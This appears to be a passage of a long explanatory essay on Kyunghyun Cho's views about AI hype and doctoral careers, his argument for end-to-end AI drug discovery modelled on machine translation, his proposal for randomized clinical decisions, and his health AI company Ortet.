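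Fear of automation may send more people into doctoral programmes. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study at one university, found that students considered AI research safer than programming and felt pressure to go to graduate school. If many of them enrol, they could recreate the glut Cho described.

### Hype and the narrowing of research

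Cho worried that the "outrageously heightened" attention to language models was blinding students and professors to everything else. Léon Bottou, a machine-learning researcher at a company laboratory that still published its work, had a related complaint. Bottou met Cho at the airport on the way home from ICLR 2025 in Singapore, and Cho told him to tweet what he was saying. The opinions in Bottou's *Two lessons from ICLR 2025* are his own, though Cho evidently thought at least some of them were worth spreading.

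Bottou compares the publicity around AI to a megaphone that business leaders use to announce what AI will achieve. Researchers then try to make the announcements true, for example by getting models to reason or solve mathematical exercises, and sometimes they succeed. Bottou would rather start with what models already do almost perfectly, such as writing fluently in any style, because nobody knows how they do it or why earlier models could not. He also considers closed models useless for research, since outsiders cannot tell whether a model is creative or has just learned from its users' data.

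The advice about mathematics has aged badly, because what AI has since proved shows that this piece of hype was well worth trying to turn into reality. Bottou's question about how models do what they do holds up better. Doctoral students can also study it on open models without a company's computing budget, so it gives them more practical help than anything in Cho's post.

Cho's book review *&lt;The Atomic Human&gt; by Neil Lawrence*, posted just before the piece on NeurIPS, shows his own dislike of a single grand goal. He observes that many, if not most, of AI's scientific leaders came to the field through science fiction about intelligent machines. He never much liked science fiction, and to him AI has always been "the best tool for solving challenging problems". Someone who wants tools has good reason to keep developing many methods. He also praises Lawrence for asking how people should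 relate to machines and how many decisions to hand over to them, and he doubts that an "absolute level of intelligence" means much. Even if he is right, what the machines can do still matters a great deal to a student choosing a career.

### Reactions

Readers who discussed the post online that Christmas were divided. One who had finished a doctorate four years earlier and joined an industry lab found it accurate. Others thought the students were entitled, or blamed supervisors for letting them expect such jobs. A former Google researcher said that even in the good years, colleagues with highly cited theoretical papers were not promoted because they had not contributed to a product. Another reader replied that some labs, including Google Brain and DeepMind, did promote people for their papers. These anonymous recollections are weak evidence, but they suggest that the freedom Cho remembered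 depended heavily on the employer.

A deeper objection is that a research education shouldn't be judged by whether companies hire its graduates. In *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry*, Raffel rejects the assumption that research is useful only if it improves a product or makes money. Raffel's laboratory has often deliberately avoided being useful to industry, for example by studying how scattered communities could build powerful models together. This is a good defence of academic research, but it is little comfort to a student who enrolled for the career Cho described and still needs a job.

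## 2025 and 2026: drug discovery, a health AI company and complaints about AI hype

Cho thinks of AI as a tool for hard problems, and he has chosen to work on medicine. In 2025, while still at Genentech, he argued in *Drug Discovery may be in the Cold War Era* that drug researchers are repeating a mistake that translation researchers made decades ago. He wrote the post to explain a tweet from a month earlier. He called the post "casual, hastily-written and naive", but it is one of the most ambitious arguments on his blog, and he now runs a company trying something very similar.

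### How translation stopped waiting for linguistics

During the Cold War, governments wanted to read their enemies' documents quickly, and researchers assumed that machines would translate well once people knew how language works. Their rule-based systems analysed the words and grammar of a sentence, worked out its meaning, and then ran the steps in reverse to write it in another language. Cho thinks he probably translates Korean into English in much the same way. But linguists never completed the rules, and he says the systems never spread beyond narrow uses. That is a little harsh, since a rule-based system called Systran ran Babel Fish, the web's best-known free translator in the late 1990s, although its translations were often poor.

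In the late 1980s Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM revived an idea from the 1940s. They treated a French sentence $f$ as an English sentence $e$ that had been garbled on its way to the reader, so that translating it meant guessing the original. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each guess:

$$P(e \mid f) = \frac{P(e) \times P(f \mid e)}{P(f)}$$

Since $P(f)$ is the same for every candidate, the system can ignore it and pick the $e$ with the largest $P(e) \times P(f \mid e)$. The system can learn $P(e)$, how likely anyone is to write that English sentence, from English text alone. It learns $P(f \mid e)$, how likely the French sentence is given the English one, from pairs of translated sentences.

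The French sentence "J'ai faim" can serve as an example, with invented numbers. "I am hungry" is a common sentence, so its $P(e)$ might be 0.02, and if $P(f \mid e)$ is 0.1, the product is $0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.002$. "I have hunger" matches the French word for word, so its $P(f \mid e)$ is higher, at 0.3. But almost nobody writes it, so its $P(e)$ is 0.0005 and the product is $0.0005 \times 0.3 = 0.00015$. The first product is about 13 times larger, so the system chooses "I am hungry" without any rule about French idioms.

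Researchers first used neural networks in translation to replace single components of statistical systems, such as the table of matching phrases. This began about 15 years before the post, and Cho's own first work on translation took this approach. The big improvement came with end-to-end learning, which trains one system to go straight from the source sentence to the finished translation. The attention paper used this later method. Modern systems estimate $P(e \mid f)$ directly and no longer multiply the two factors, so Cho overstates when he writes that IBM's approach is "precisely" what drives them. They do, like IBM's approach, learn from correlations in large amounts of text.

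Those correlations can capture a surprising amount. Cho told the Super Data Science Podcast about an early demonstration in which he typed a sentence about Korea with a placeholder for an unknown word before the name. Although nobody had taught the system geopolitics, it translated the name as South Korea when the sentence called the country a friend of the United States, and as North Korea when it said enemy.

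### Looking for drugs without waiting for biology

A typical drug project starts with a target, usually a protein that biologists believe contributes to a disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on the target, and the company tests the best ones in cells, then in animals, then in people, dropping most along the way. Cho suspects researchers have taken on a harder problem than they need to, because working out exactly how symptoms arise may be harder than finding something that relieves them. Most AI tools for drug discovery speed up only one stage, which reminds him of the years when neural networks were components of larger translation systems.

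He would replace the stages with one model that learns "all possible correlations" among symptoms, patients' characteristics, treatments, the chemical properties of drugs and the scientific literature. Researchers could use the model to predict what a drug might do for a group of patients who had never taken it. If the evidence were already strong, they might go straight to clinical trials or even skip part of them. Otherwise, they would use the model to find the smallest set of experiments that could supply the missing evidence. Every result would also improve predictions for other diseases, so a finding about cancer might help with diabetes.

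Cho admits that we might learn less biology this way. He also acknowledges that drug discovery is already partly empirical, since people take Tylenol although nobody fully knows how it works. He also gives the example of aircraft, which engineers design using simplified equations whose unknown quantities they estimate from simulations and experiments. This example is a good argument against waiting for complete knowledge, but it gives little support for learning mainly from correlations, because the equations come from physics.

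In *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, a 2023 review in the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry*, Arash Sadri tried to measure how much drug discovery owes to biological understanding. Sadri went through about 32,000 articles and patents and concluded that only 9.4% of approved small-molecule drugs came from tests against a chosen target. This supports Cho less strongly than it first appears, because the review goes back 150 years and target-based work became dominant only in recent decades. The review also leaves out antibodies and other large molecules, which companies usually design against a known target. In 2014, Jörg Eder and two colleagues at Novartis looked only at the first drugs of their kind approved in the United States between 1999 and 2013, and traced 78 of the 113 to target-based work.

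Even Sadri's figure would not show that a model can find drugs in medical records. People discovered many of the other drugs through experiments that required no theory of the disease. They gave a substance to cells, animals or patients and watched what happened.

### Why patients are harder than sentences

Machine translation had unusually good data. Canada's parliament publishes its proceedings in English and French, and the European Parliament in many languages, so researchers had millions of sentences paired with correct translations. Medicine has no equivalent, because a patient's record shows what happened on the treatment the doctor chose, but not what would have happened on a different one.

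This matters because doctors do not choose at random which patients get a drug. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 5% to 4% in mild ones. There are 1,000 patients of each kind, and doctors give the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Deaths, severe cases | Deaths, mild cases | Deaths, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the drug | 240 of 800 | 8 of 200 | 248 of 1,000 |
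| Not given the drug | 80 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 120 of 1,000 |

The drug helps both groups, yet patients who take it die twice as often as those who don't. A statistician can correct for severity if the records include it. Otherwise, adding more records will only make the wrong answer more precise. If doctors had tossed a coin to decide whether each patient got the drug, the death rates would have been about 17% with it and 22.5% without it, making the benefit clear.

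Correlations like these are acceptable in a translation system, which only has to predict what a translator would write, but anyone choosing a treatment needs to know what will change if the patient takes it. Cho acknowledges that the statistical approach can pick up spurious correlations, is fragile when conditions change, and needs a lot of data. He proposes including clinical trials and natural experiments, such as a US state suddenly cutting people off Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or a drug running out in one part of the world. A shortage affects patients however ill they are, so comparing people before and during it can separate the drug's effect from the doctors' choices.

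Researchers already do some of this with drugs that are on the market. Klee's *We need to industrialize virtual synthetic repurposing trials* describes studies that imitate a trial using existing patient records. One found 51% less oesophageal cancer among Taiwanese patients who took metformin, a diabetes drug, and another found 21% less dementia among Koreans on a newer class of diabetes drugs. These results are good leads, but people who take a drug can differ from those who don't in ways that aren't recorded. Newly invented molecules are even harder to study because no patient has taken them.

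Models of whole medical histories have improved quickly too. Delphi-2M estimates a person's risk of more than 1,200 conditions over a decade ahead, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, though it is less reliable for mental illness and other conditions that follow less regular patterns. Topol, who compares it with similar models, expects accuracy to rise as researchers combine more kinds of data. HealthFormer comes closer to Cho's proposal because it forecasts what a treatment will do, which is a different task from forecasting who will fall ill. Its developers trained it on data from more than 15,000 people, and it correctly predicted the effects of treatments in published trials, according to PulseAugur's *HealthFormer model simulates interventions and predicts disease outcomes*. This is encouraging and suggests that a model can learn something about treatment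 from a fairly small number of closely studied people. Predicting the outcome of a future trial of a new kind of drug would be a much stronger test.

Checking the answer also takes far longer for a drug than for a translation. A reader can usually spot a bad translation in seconds, and Cho was almost certain that his mother would understand his post through machine translation, but a drug may need years of observation. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* points out that most AI systems in drug development learn mainly from laboratory and animal data, which are an imperfect guide to people. This supports Cho's wish for more human data. The article also points out that every drug must still show a benefit in patients or on an accepted substitute measure, which limits how much time his method could save, however good the model is.

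Chatomics' *AI in pharma* (2026), a newsletter for bioinformaticians, reports that AI is already useful for running trials and preparing submissions to regulators, but is "mostly still crawling" in biology itself. Cho could reply that this is because companies add AI to individual stages of their existing process instead of using it to join the stages together. The newsletter attributes the slow progress to data that are noisy, sparse and dependent on context. If that is right, joining the stages will not help much until somebody collects better data.

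### Asking doctors to toss a coin

Cho had already suggested a way to get those data in *An outrageous idea*, his 2024 proposal for a clinical trial that would cover a whole society and never end. He had become interested in health care partly through his own illnesses, including thyroid cancer.

He starts from the premise that "no decision in healthcare is certain". Ordinary randomized trials handle uncertainty well, but they are expensive, hard to run for rare diseases, and slow when a disease takes decades to develop. Their results can also become outdated as viruses and populations change. So whenever a doctor cannot choose between two reasonable options, Cho wants the doctor to record both and let a random number generator decide. Over millions of visits, the health system would collect randomized evidence about almost every common treatment and could keep it current.

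A narrower version worked in 2020, when doctors in British hospitals randomly assigned Covid patients to several available treatments in the RECOVERY trial. Within a few months, they found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives.

Cho goes further and would have doctors randomize even when they lean towards one option, choosing each in proportion to their belief that it is better. He says patients would lose nothing compared with current practice. That is true of a tie, but not of a doctor who is 70% confident in treatment A. If the confidence is justified, always prescribing A gives the patient a 70% chance of getting the better treatment. Randomizing in proportion gives

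$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58,$$

or 58%. Society might well gain, since a mistaken belief would no longer send every patient to the wrong drug. But today's patient gives up 12 percentage points for the sake of later ones, and ought to be asked first.

Cho acknowledges that the scheme cannot test treatments doctors don't yet know about, so conventional trials of new drugs would continue. The scheme would therefore give his end-to-end model good evidence about old drugs and much less about new ones.

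### Choosing which data to collect

When Cho left Genentech on 16 January 2026, he noted that a 41-year-old Korean man has about 41 years left on average, which put him at the turning point of his life. He said he would be fully back at NYU, where he would give his students the attention they were due and think about higher education in the age of AI.

Two podcasts with him came out on 24 March. On the Super Data Science Podcast he argued that large models already capture most of the correlations in the data they are given. He thinks researchers should now work on algorithms that choose which data to collect. For example, a researcher looking for a protein that binds to a particular target cannot test every possible protein. An algorithm can pick a small batch for a laboratory to test, then use the results to pick the next batch, and so find a good binder much sooner.

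This improves on the 2025 post, which mentions such experiments but focuses mostly on capturing correlations. An experimenter who decides which protein to test does not have to work out a doctor's reasons for choosing it. But the example comes from an easier part of drug discovery. A laboratory can test many proteins and discard the failures, while a trial in people is slow and has to protect everyone who takes part. Cho said that the physical world is much more fragile than software.

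He was bolder on the other programme, judging by the episode description of The Information Bottleneck's *Why Healthcare Is AI's Hardest and Most Important Problem* (2026). The conversation covered how language models trained on both scientific papers and clinical data could compress 50 years of drug development into five. The idea was to feed clinical results back through the whole system, so that patients' outcomes change how the model designs molecules. Asked what he would do with $10 billion, Cho said he would buy a hospital network in the Midwest. That would give him patients' records and perhaps doctors willing to choose treatments by coin toss, which computing power can't supply.

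The same episode covered the GLP-1 drugs for obesity, which took about 40 years to get from discovery to use for weight loss. They offer some evidence for both sides. They began with basic research on a gut hormone, the kind of biology Cho would not wait for, but people already benefit from them while scientists are still working out how they act on the brain.

### The complaint about AI researchers

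In July 2026, Cho complained on X that AI researchers belittle other fields by promising that AGI will solve those fields' problems. His remarks fit his dislike of the hero scientist narrative, because the promise puts AGI in the hero's role.

Biologists heard such promises in the 2000s, when much of the work on protein design was still to come. Works in Progress' *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines* quotes a researcher who remembers papers from that decade that gave the impression that protein design was finished, with new folds and docking "solved" by 2003 and enzymes by 2008.

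The leading AI companies' conduct is more respectful than the talk Cho objected to. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) reported that Anthropic has hired biologists and is building laboratories for experiments. OpenAI opened *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) by crediting the life sciences with doing more for human welfare than any other applied science. In late November, AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed* listed a report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were asking biotechnology firms for drug data. The companies would need this data less if they expected AGI to work out medicine from first principles.

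Cho's own post is open to a milder form of the same complaint. He tells drug researchers to "steer away from obsessing over every minute detail" of biology, and his confidence comes from machine translation, a field he knew nothing about when Bengio suggested it. His post differs in proposing a method, naming its weaknesses and saying what data it needs, so specialists can argue with it. The promise of 50 years' progress in five is harder to tell apart from the hype. In November, the head of Novartis expected AI to cut drug development from 12 years to eight within a decade. The two forecasts are about different things, but the drug company's is clearly more modest.

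### Ortet

On 29 September 2026, Ortet (2026) announced its launch as a "frontier" AI laboratory for health, with Cho as co-founder and chief executive. He remains a professor at NYU. Thoreau, a company that builds and buys health technology businesses, has committed $500 million for computing, data, research and staff. Cho's co-founders include Jeff Hammerbacher, who started the data company Cloudera and once ran Facebook's data team, and two former colleagues from Genentech.

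Ortet plans to build one model around the individual patient that covers biology, treatment, hospital operations and payment. Knowledge from one area is supposed to improve the model's work in the others. Cho wrote something similar in 2025 about cancer data helping with diabetes. Pennic (2026), in *Ortet Launches with $500M from Thoreau to Build Frontier AI Lab*, contrasts this plan with products that do a single job, such as taking notes during an appointment or checking insurance claims. The company has its first cluster of AI chips and expects to work with customers from the start, but it announced no finished product or results at launch.

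A general model of health only partly fits Cho's wish in 2023 for a steady stream of small, tangible benefits. He had complained then that nobody at the Senate hearing was discussing better and fairer health care, and a large model can have many modest uses. But it is still a grand project, and he ended the 2025 post by promising that end-to-end drug discovery would tackle "every disease for every one".

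The early benefits may well be administrative. Thoreau's other businesses include Ensemble, which manages more than $55 billion in patient revenue for health care providers. According to Chatomics' newsletter, AI is most useful today in routine processes. Faster billing would help a hospital, though patients might not notice.

The publicity is also awkward for a critic of the hero scientist narrative. Ortet introduced Cho as an "AI pioneer" and put the attention mechanism near the top of his credentials. In March he had told the story quite differently. Bahdanau, then an intern, came in one morning with the idea and sketched it on paper, and Cho found his own idea of the night before too primitive to say aloud. (In the same interview he called Bengio, LeCun and Hinton "visionaries", so the hero story is evidently hard to give up.)

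Cho now has a large commercial interest in people believing that AI trained on health data will transform medicine. He had one before, at Prescient Design and Genentech, but as chief executive he also has to attract customers and staff. In the March conversation he argued that regulation of AI should follow deployment. Drug regulators, by contrast, require evidence before a company may sell anything, and a maker of medical AI has an obvious reason to prefer being regulated after deployment.

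Cho published his main arguments before Ortet launched, but the company's funding is still a reason for outsiders to check its claims, as the effective altruist money behind the extinction warnings is a reason to check those. Hospitals with no stake in Ortet could randomly choose the patients for whom doctors use its model and compare how they fare with other patients, much as Cho recommended in 2024.
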